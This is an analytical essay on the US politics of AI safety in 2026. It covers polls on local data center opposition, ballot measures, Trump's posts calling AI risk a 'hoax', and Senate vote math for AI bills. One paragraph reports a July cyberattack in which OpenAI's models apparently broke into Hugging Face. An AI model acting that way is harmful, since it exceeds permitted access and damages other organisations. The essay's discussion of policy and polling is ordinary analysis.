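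Data centers could use 11.8% of U.S. electricity by 2030, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. They use little of the nation's water, but one large campus can strain a small town's supply. Most existing data centers are in cities, but developers plan to build most new ones in rural areas. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that 80% of planned sites are in red states, so many of the people who will live near them are Republicans.

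### Environmental concern

The 13-point gap between the parties in concern about AI's environmental impact comes from a 2025 poll, and it has since widened. AP-NORC and EPIC repeated the poll in July 2026 with 3,424 adults. The share who were extremely or very concerned rose from 41% to 53%, according to *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026). Concern rose more among Democrats, from about half to about two-thirds, than among Republicans, from about a third (Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll*, 2025) to about four in ten. These rounded figures imply a gap of roughly 25 points.

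AP-NORC's September poll on government priorities for AI had similar results. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call minimizing environmental harm highly important, the Los Angeles Times reports, though the parties agreed about keeping AI under human control. An advocate who combined a call for human control with environmental demands would be adding a more partisan issue.

### Opposition to a data center nearby

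In most polls that ask about a data center in people's own area, most Republicans oppose it. The table combines Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the ABC poll carried by The Pulse of NH, an NBC News poll described in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why MAGA and the Left Are Both Turning on AI Data Centers* (2026), and a survey of 1,000 adults whose researchers wrote Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The last row is a New York Times and Siena College poll of likely voters, cited in Stan's *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax* (2026). It asked about building data centers to power AI, without saying where.

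| Poll in 2026 | Where | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Local | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Talking Points Memo, August | Local | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| NBC News, reported in September | Local | 81% | 57% | 24 |
| ABC, October | Local | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Not specified | 75% | 47% | 28 |

Most of these gaps are about as wide as the gap in environmental concern, and wider than the 16-point gap on whether AI is bad for society. Data centers unite voters only in that most people in each party don't want one nearby.

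Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy, found even more opposition. In its August poll of 2,045 registered voters, 75% opposed a data center near their home, up from 42% on the same question a year earlier. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 75 among Democrats, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The 32-point difference between the parties overstates their division, because when 1% of voters switch from support to opposition, the net figure moves by two points. The gap in the share opposed is probably closer to 16 points.

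Not every poll finds that most Republicans oppose data centers. In a July survey by Politico and Public First, 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 53% of Harris voters. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* adds that opposition had grown faster among Democrats.

Still, so much Republican opposition is striking, given that President Trump has said towns without data centers will be "backwards and poor." Cohen expected party cues to work best on ambiguous policies, and a data center down the road, with its noise and demand for water, is less ambiguous than a welfare plan in a newspaper. Trump's position seems to matter more when the question is less local. In the ABC poll, 53% of MAGA Republicans supported building more data centers nationally. Plautz and Marshall (2026) report in *What do people know about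 data centers?* that views also shifted in a February Politico poll when it linked the projects to Trump.

If voters rely less on party cues about data centers because the buildings are near their homes, linking AI safety to data centers may not make it less partisan, since licensing AI models doesn't affect a particular neighborhood. Annenberg's survey also suggests that opinions on the two subjects can change separately. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

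### Forty-six of 49 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 restrictive results out of 47 for the year up to November 13. Clarksville, Arkansas, then approved two measures in favor of a data center on December 1, bringing the count to 46 restrictive results out of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote later in December.

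Many of the margins were very large. In Ohio, 79% of voters in Sunbury voted to ban large facilities and 87% in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Ballots are secret, but margins this large are hard to reach without Republican votes. In a town where half the voters are Republicans, a 79% vote for a ban would require support from at least 58% of the Republicans, even if everyone else voted for it.

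The measures are a poor sample of the country, though. More than half began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and residents are most likely to organize one where a developer has already upset them. The local votes on moratoriums drew about 266,000 ballots in total, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues. Many measures were also narrow. Some lasted 180 days, and the most common type in the Midwest applied only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts.

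Clarksville is a counterexample. About 1,000 people voted, and 65% approved bonds for a $6.6 billion project already under construction. WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that the developer had given $150,000 to the school district and opened an office in town. The local Republican legislator promised more than 200 permanent jobs, but one of the leading opponents was a former Republican legislator, so the argument there did not follow party lines either.

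### Power bills, water and carbon

One explanation for the Republican opposition is that people don't associate power bills, noise and farmland with a party, as they do climate change. Some evidence supports this. Pew found that 43% of Americans considered data centers a major reason for higher power bills, with similar shares in both parties, according to techyes' *43 percent of Americans blame data centers*. The pollster who ran Heatmap's surveys told Pluribus News, in *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, that the growing opposition was mostly about energy costs.

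But when people explain their views, they mention the environment more often than money. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo published, 28% of respondents named environmental harm, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility costs. Gallup found a similar order in the spring, when at least half of opponents cited resources such as water, energy and farmland, and roughly 20% cited bills or the cost of living, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*.

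However, "the environment" covers two different worries, local damage and climate change. Dawn Vogel, a Republican county supervisor in Iowa, objects to data centers because of their effects on local land and water. A self-described strong Republican in Florida told the AP that they would take land better used for farming or left alone. Neither objection depends on a view about global warming. Republicans may be distinguishing local damage from climate change, rather than economic concerns from environmental ones.

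Even a demand that sounds like climate policy can win support from most Republicans. In the July AP-NORC poll, 56% of Republicans and about 80% of Democrats wanted to require data centers to run on clean energy. Only 34% of Republicans in the same poll thought human activity was the main cause of climate change. A Republican can favor wind turbines for a data center because they would leave more power for everyone else.

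The evidence doesn't settle whether these issues unite or divide voters. The figures on people's reasons combine both parties, so Republicans and Democrats might have quite different objections. Telling a pollster that you oppose a data center is also easier than saying you are "extremely" or "very" concerned, which alone could explain why more Republicans express opposition than that level of concern. A better test would show Republicans a campaign against a data center and randomly vary whether its stated purpose is saving water, lowering bills or cutting carbon emissions.

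Campaigners describe the same votes in very different ways. In WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026), Beth Corea, who won a council seat in a small Kentucky city after organizing against a data center project, said the fight set the public against multimillion-dollar developers and that people were tired of two-party conflict. Elizabeth Bast of the climate group Oil Change saw the November results as a rejection of Trump's "fossil fuel giveaways" and wars. The Mother Jones article places data centers in the history of environmental racism, because companies often build them in communities of color. It traces much of the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI. That history is part of the movement, but a Republican who hears mainly from national environmental groups may conclude that opposing data centers means opposing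 the president.

### Who wants a moratorium?

A data center moratorium is a temporary ban on building new data centers. Its supporters disagree on how long it should last and what should end it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on large new AI data centers. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Ocasio-Cortez co-sponsors, would pause construction until federal AI rules exist, according to electionodds.live's *AI index*. This prominent bill joins the data center and AI safety causes by making AI regulation a condition of further construction. Republicans also associate Ocasio-Cortez with the Green New Deal. The AI Pact links the two causes more loosely. *Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers*, from AInauten, reports that more than 15 politicians promised action on both in the pact.

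State bills on data centers mostly leave out AI safety. By March, at least 12 states had bills to pause data center construction. Oklahoma's would stop construction until November 2029 while regulators study water, utility rates and property values. New Hampshire's would last a year and set up a committee on environmental impacts. In July, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for up to a year to allow a review. None of these studies would examine whether an AI system might escape human control.

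Local groups often want more permanent restrictions. Conserve Ohio is seeking a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, and has asked legislators for a 12-month moratorium in the meantime. In WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, another opponent, Angela Huffman of the farm group Farm Action, says she does not oppose AI in general.

Republicans who oppose data centers tend to ask for fair prices and local control. In Kentucky, Representative Josh Bray sponsored a bill to protect other customers from higher electricity rates and uphold local zoning. James Comer, a Kentucky congressman running for governor, wants to end the industry's tax breaks. An Arkansas senator filed a bill in December to make data centers pay the full cost of their power. These remedies suit conservatives far better than a new federal agency would, which may be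 one reason solution aversion hasn't kept Republicans from opposing data centers.

Environmental groups are not united behind a moratorium either. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026) promotes clean power for data centers. It found that voters support data centers run on clean energy by 25 points and oppose those run on fossil fuels by 16. Construction unions, which are usually allied with Democrats, want the building jobs.

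### Would fewer data centers make AI safer?

The argument for a data center moratorium as a safety measure is that companies need enormous amounts of computing to train and run the most capable models, so a shortage of places to put chips should slow them down. Local opposition already has some effect. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, by Heatmap's count, and developers have canceled planned projects worth over $260 billion in 2026.

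The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risks and covered the federal bill in its newsletter *AISN #71*, doubts that this would help much. It argues that companies would build data centers elsewhere, and that AI could keep improving without new ones. Existing data centers can train new models, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Moving takes time, however. If local votes block ten sites and companies replace eight of them six months later, the industry has still lost two sites and delayed the other eight. National Law Review expects the new limits to make additional capacity harder and slower to build, although it sees no fall in demand. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving to the next county, but they could still build abroad. Trump has threatened to penalize American companies that do so, which might deter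 some of them.

But a delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time. Six months could let Congress write rules or let researchers improve their methods for controlling AI, but a moratorium requires neither. It also doesn't restrict what happens in existing data centers, so a company short of computing power could serve fewer customers and keep training its most dangerous model. If construction moved overseas, it would be harder to enforce American rules on who may operate large numbers of chips, which are among the policies AI safety advocates most want.

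A moratorium could therefore slow AI somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much, and it is a crude way to make AI safer. A better argument for a moratorium is that its supporters might win concessions in exchange for lifting it.

### The moratorium as leverage

In *AI Factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, Gage calls the movement for a data center moratorium the main source of popular power for "AI populists," progressives who worry mainly about who controls the technology. They expect slower construction to make stronger regulation politically thinkable and give companies a reason to negotiate. Thousands of voters have turned out against data centers, far more than would attend a meeting about model licensing.

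Some evidence suggests that data center opponents are already worried about AI itself. A poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, reported by Axios, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data center. Axios concluded that the buildings had become a stand-in for anger about an AI future that many Americans don't want. But when people in the August survey gave their own reasons, only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry.

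Gage notes that some populists consider data centers the wrong issue to tie to AI regulation. One good reason to agree is that companies can settle the dispute without making AI any safer. They can pay for their own power, use less water or fund the local school. After the November votes, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment, power and water. Residents who get what they asked for have no reason to hold out for a licensing law, which a town council could not pass.

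Nearly all opponents of data centers are peaceful, but a safety group that joined them would also have to answer for the conduct of allies it had not chosen. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the house of a councilmember who had voted for a data center and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS," according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

A federal moratorium tied to AI rules answers part of this objection, because Congress would control both the moratorium and the rules, and a company could not end the pause by helping one town. But many voters would accept less. In a July Morning Consult poll published as ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), only 29% said communities should limit construction because the costs outweighed the benefits. Another 42% thought data centers were beneficial but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect local residents.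 Companies could meet those conditions without changing the AI that runs in their data centers.

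## Can opponents tie AI safety to the left whatever its advocates do?

On September 14, 2026, President Trump gave AI safety a partisan label its advocates had not chosen. He wrote on Truth Social that people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centers are bad for a neighborhood "are the same people" who predicted that climate change would end the world. He also called them revolutionaries and hinted that they worked for enemies of the United States. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes the post.

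### The hoax posts

The posts came after a week of warnings from inside the AI industry. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call.

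Trump replied that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX," like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another post he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared the warnings to "their Global Warming Scam," according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. On September 21, according to the conservative outlet Townhall (2026), he wrote that the people who once said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were now saying the same about AI, and that this was the bigger hoax.

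The people Trump was answering had not proposed any alliance with climate groups. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes his posts as a response to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who wanted more government oversight. All three run companies that depend on data centers. Musk has donated to Trump, and Altman had met him the week before at a Republican convention in Dallas. In one post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, a question that fits business executives better than the radical left.

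However, the "same people" post also mentioned opponents of data centers, and climate groups are active among them. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already combined the two causes in their moratorium bill. The post was wrong about Amodei and Altman but partly right about that bill's supporters.

It was wrong about Republican voters too. In a Fox News poll from late February and early March, 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Gallup found that 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change. The two polls sampled different people, but together they suggest that at most about one in ten of the Republicans who were highly concerned about AI also worry greatly about the climate.

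Other Republicans and conservative broadcasters quickly took up the comparison. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. But Johnson interpreted "hoax" more narrowly. He said Trump was rejecting the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A Republican could accept Johnson's version and still worry about AI-assisted hacking or want companies to test their models.

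The left-leaning National Memo collected examples from conservative media in *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. The podcaster Ben Shapiro and the Fox hosts Sean Hannity, Laura Ingraham, Jesse Watters and Will Cain all compared AI warnings to climate warnings. Hannity said that Barack Obama was urging Democrats to spread fear about AI as they had about global warming. Hannity and Ingraham both brought up Al Gore, a well-known Democrat, in a story about technology executives.

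Trump later softened his position on policy. By October he had met several technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Because these remarks were about what the government should do, Republicans who had accepted in September that the warnings came from the left had little reason to change their minds.

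### Earlier labels

Trump had applied a left-wing label to AI before. In July 2025 he signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias. It covered how chatbots answer questions about subjects such as race and history, and had nothing to do with losing control of AI.

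Companies use the word "safety" both for research on keeping AI under human control and for rules about what a chatbot may say, so an opponent can move from one to the other without seeming to change the subject. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article hostile to AI regulation, does this when it treats safety as a polite word for censorship. One reader commented that gun owners had learned to distrust the word because they saw it as a disguise for gun control. The name "AI safety" can therefore provoke partisan suspicion even when an advocate never mentions race or climate.

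The Dossier's main accusation is against Humans First, which calls itself nonpartisan and campaigns for state AI laws. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California without advertising where they worked. The Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Coefficient Giving is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. The Dossier concludes that left-wing donors built a false grassroots movement to influence conservatives.

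Humans First had done much of what someone worried about a Democratic label would recommend. Its cofounders included Joe Allen, a close associate of Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser and host of the *War Room* show. The Dossier treats Allen's recruitment as the cleverest part of the alleged deception, so it uses the group's outreach to conservatives as evidence against it. The accusation rested on the group's ties to donors and staff, which a group can have without taking any position on climate change.

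The article's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. A group's funding doesn't show whether its supporters are sincere, and the article acknowledges that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have come to their concerns about AI independently. Its complaint about disclosure is more serious, because if a group leaves its founders' employer off its website, an opponent can present the connection as a discovery.

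Officials in Washington made similar claims. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In the week before Trump's posts, Sacks and his cohosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop," or psychological operation, tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Trump then added his own grievances to these claims.

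### Who spread the accusations?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was promoting these attacks online. Johnston is an advocate on the other side. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included connecting AI safety to the "woke left," calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," and arguing that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time and spiked right after Coxon's resignation.

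Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Some belonged to people linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, or the industry-affiliated political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism."

This is good evidence that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation amplified the left-wing label, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from industry. The sudden rise in attacks would also be expected if hundreds of people had reacted separately to the same news, a resignation that drew 173 million views. Johnston acknowledges that commentators with no known industry ties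 also posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss AI warnings as company hype, and that well-funded groups promote the warnings.

Several of the attacks had nothing to do with the left. Townhall, for example, argues that regulation would let the big AI companies capture their regulators and pass their liability on to taxpayers. Opponents can make the same argument against any licensing law, however carefully its supporters avoid progressive causes. If calling AI safety "woke" didn't work, they could switch to this argument, much as the fossil fuel industry could argue about cost as well as science.

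### Did the label change Republican opinion?

None of the main polls on AI can be used to measure the effect of Trump's posts, because none has results for the same question from shortly before and shortly after September 14, with Republicans' answers reported separately.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a partisan gap in general concern about AI in June, before Trump's posts, so the posts cannot have started it. Pew has not published a later reading. The Fox News question about AI taking control of humans would be a good baseline for measuring the posts' effect, because it is close to what Trump called a hoax. Before the posts, MAGA supporters were among the most worried voters, with 61% extremely or very concerned, compared with 52% of all voters. If Fox asked again and concern had fallen much further among MAGA supporters than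 among other voters, that would be strong evidence that Trump had changed his supporters' minds.

In a late September Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. But this comparison covers the whole public, so Democrats and Republicans could have moved in opposite directions without changing the total much.

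Politico's poll began the day before the first posts and ended the day after, so it combines answers from people who had heard about them with answers from people who couldn't have. Polls taken soon afterward have no earlier results to compare with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans. Views were not closely tied to age or party, and were more closely tied to people's expectations about jobs. These results would be surprising if Trump's supporters had abandoned their worries in two days. Townhall, which agreed with Trump, admitted that public opinion had "not yet caught up."

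Two days is a short time, though, and Republican support for the Green New Deal had months to fall. Even with a perfectly timed pair of polls, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of the posts, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the attacks on both came within the same week. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. The warnings could have made Republicans more worried while Trump made them less worried, with no visible change overall.

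### Republicans who kept their distance

Some Republicans had taken positions on AI that were hard to reconcile with the president's. In June, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called for AI rules in distinctly Republican terms. He wrote that his party had let Democrats benefit from public concern about large technology companies by failing to adopt a sensible framework. The Western Journal's *Ron DeSantis Calls Out Fellow Republicans for an AI Blunder* (2026) quotes him as saying that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do what they want was neither acceptable nor politically viable. He also doubted that Democrats would write good AI policy.

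That same month Byron Donalds, Trump's choice to succeed DeSantis, broke with the president over who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI the same day. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation program.

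All of these Republicans took their positions before the hoax posts, so those positions don't show that anyone resisted the label. The evidence from after the posts is more limited. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Bannon and Sanders were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington forum held on September 15, the day after Trump's first posts. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a "national security framework" on AI and a one-year moratorium on new data center construction in the state. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted sponsored a bill to make data centers pay their own utility bills. Talking Points Memo's *Breaking Down the Different Flavors of GOP Midterms Cope* describes both men as candidates in competitive races who are trying to show some independence from Trump.

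Republican donors were worried too, but mainly about losing the election. One told Politico anonymously that AI might not kill everyone but "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," according to The Daily Beast. Another wanted the president to show more empathy for people's anxieties. A third said Trump's enthusiasm for AI was not the problem, because voters weren't paying attention to AI beyond data centers and cared more about the price of diesel and the war in Iran.

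The first donor had some reason to worry. In late September, 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and independents were siding with Democrats on the issue. But a politician who breaks with Trump because an election is close may return to him afterward. Husted's bill and Rogers's moratorium also deal more with power bills and construction than with catastrophic risk. DeSantis and Hawley are better evidence that a Republican can treat AI regulation as a conservative cause, since both spoke up well before the fall campaign.

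### What does staying out of other causes still buy?

These events support two conclusions about whether advocates should keep away from progressive causes. One is that keeping away hardly matters, because opponents will call AI safety left-wing anyway. Trump used the label against the heads of three technology companies, one of them a donor of his, and The Dossier used it against a group with a *War Room* correspondent among its founders. If staying out of climate politics didn't protect these targets from the label, it may not protect anyone else.

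The other conclusion is that more people believe the label when the ties are real. Trump can call Musk part of the radical left, but a conservative who has followed Musk for years has reasons to doubt it. The same conservative would have less reason to doubt that label for a group that had marched for the Green New Deal. Staying out of progressive and ecological causes also helps Republicans who want to defend AI safety. DeSantis can say that his concerns have nothing to do with the left, but this would be harder if the main AI safety bill also taxed carbon.

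The two conclusions differ on how much damage a false label does. In an invented example, the label lowers Republican support for a bill by 10 points if the bill's backers campaign with climate groups, and by 4 points if they don't. Opponents in this example always label a campaign with such ties, but used to label a single-issue campaign only one time in five. The single-issue campaign then lost 0.8 points on average, 9.2 fewer than a campaign with ties. Now that the president labels everyone, it loses the full 4 points, which is 6 fewer. If a false label did as much damage as a true one, avoiding ties would now make no difference.

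Research on party cues gives some support to the pessimistic view. The students Cohen studied followed what they took to be their party's position, but nobody disputed the report they were given of that position. When Trump made his claims about AI, executives he had recently been meeting immediately contradicted him, as did Bannon, who has a large following among Trump's supporters. No experiment has tested whether that kind of contradiction protects a cause.

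Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning Republicans to read about one of two organizations that support licensing advanced AI models, one that works only on AI and one that also campaigns on climate change. Half of each group would then read Trump's "same people" post, and everyone would say how dangerous they think AI is and whether they support licensing. If the post lowered support equally for both organizations, that would suggest that campaigning on climate change doesn't make the label more damaging. If it lowered support much more for the organization that campaigns on climate change, staying out of other causes would still offer some protection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two effects, the researchers would need about 12,500 Republicans, or 3,100 in each of the four groups.

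Existing data could offer a cheaper first look. Johnston's collection of posts presumably contains some attacks that cite a real connection, such as a donor or a joint march, and others that simply call AI safety left-wing. If conservatives with no ties to the industry mostly shared the first kind, that would suggest that opponents depend on advocates to give them real connections to attack. The Annenberg researchers, who interviewed the same people in the spring and summer, could interview them again and ask whether they had heard Trump call AI warnings a hoax. People who had heard it would differ in other ways from those who hadn't, but the earlier answers would at least show which Republicans were worried before he said it.

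## What does a cause lose when one party owns it?

A party label could do AI safety a lot of harm because few federal laws can pass with only one party's votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because 41 senators can filibuster a bill, blocking it by refusing to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

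The main way around the filibuster is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass bills about spending and taxes with 51 votes. The rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A tax on AI companies' profits would probably qualify, but a license requirement for training very powerful models probably would not, even if the license carried a fee. Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar distinction after the midterms. She argued that Democrats could pass some of their priorities through reconciliation, but treated a ban on stock trading by federal officials as a bill they could not pass that way.

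Under Senate rules, a majority acting alone can tax AI companies, pay displaced workers or subsidize clean power for data centers far more easily than it can require licenses for AI models. If safety advocates joined a progressive coalition that relied on Democratic votes, the coalition's economic and environmental demands could become law while the advocates' own demands still needed 60 Senate votes.

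### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 senators (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026) and at least 259 of the 435 House seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

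| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | 0 |
| Pass the Senate through reconciliation | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An AI bill that President Trump is willing to sign needs votes from four Republican senators. Overriding his veto would take votes from 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

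The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that when Democrats need four Republican votes to win, the fourth will be nearly impossible to find. Conservative media might forgive three Republicans for voting with the Democrats, since three votes change nothing. The fourth would hand Democrats a victory and could expect a well-financed primary challenger. Democrats might even need a fifth, because John Fetterman of Pennsylvania does not always vote with them. This is an opinion article, and its examples are established Democratic priorities such as health insurance subsidies and the minimum wage. AI safety could join that list if it came to be seen as a Democratic cause. The fourth Republican would risk less by voting for an AI bill that conservatives also considered theirs.

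Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes, but their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has not committed to trying. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, expects no showdown before the 2028 election, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A smaller proposal from Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. This would make a Republican cosponsor extremely valuable, but adopting the proposal would take 67 votes.

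Trump has said he will veto many Democratic bills and then start bargaining, as Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*. Congress also has to pass some bills every year, including the one that authorizes military spending, and Democrats could insist on an AI provision in one of those. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the provision.

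### One-party laws and orders

The history of environmental law suggests that a cause wins fewer laws and treaties when it loses the other party's votes. Heninger, who blamed environmentalists' choice of allies for the party split, counted the major environmental laws and amendments passed since 1945 and found that Congress passed far more from the 1960s through the 1980s, when both parties supported the cause, than it has since. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Between 1989 and 2001, presidents signed four others that the Senate never approved, including Kyoto.

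In 1990, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Total support then fell because Republican support declined and Democratic support did not rise to offset it.

Heninger's count of laws is a rough measure, because Congress did not need a second Clean Air Act and it also passed fewer laws on many other subjects. Environmental agreements could still pass when the affected industry wanted them. In 2022, with support from American manufacturers, the Senate voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, a treaty that cuts the use of planet-warming refrigerants.

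Executive action is firmer evidence for Heninger's argument. After Bush reversed Clinton's position on Kyoto, Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025.

Laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, but one party can undo a law that the other passed alone. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, through reconciliation in 2022 with no Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, with no Democratic votes, to end its tax credits for electric cars and phase out those for wind and solar power early. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries mostly survived.

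The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, lasted better. It also passed without Republican votes, and the initial backlash helped Republicans flip 66 House seats in 2010, but the law has become more popular over time, as NPR notes in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance, so the law had defenders. A licensing rule for AI models would have no such defenders, because nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented.

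AI policy has already had one reversal of this kind. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also covered civil rights, equity and support for workers, so it tied AI safety to progressive causes. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

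The equity provisions gave Republicans an easy reason to attack the order, but they may not be why Trump revoked it, since he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and actions the same day. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body that Biden's administration had set up, continued under a new name without the word "safety".

### The 99–1 vote

The Republican budget bill that cut the climate credits also produced the clearest example of the parties agreeing on AI. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money, which helped it qualify for reconciliation. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove it, sponsored by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had backed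 out of a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion. Later that day, the Senate passed the bill, including the climate cuts, with only Republican votes.

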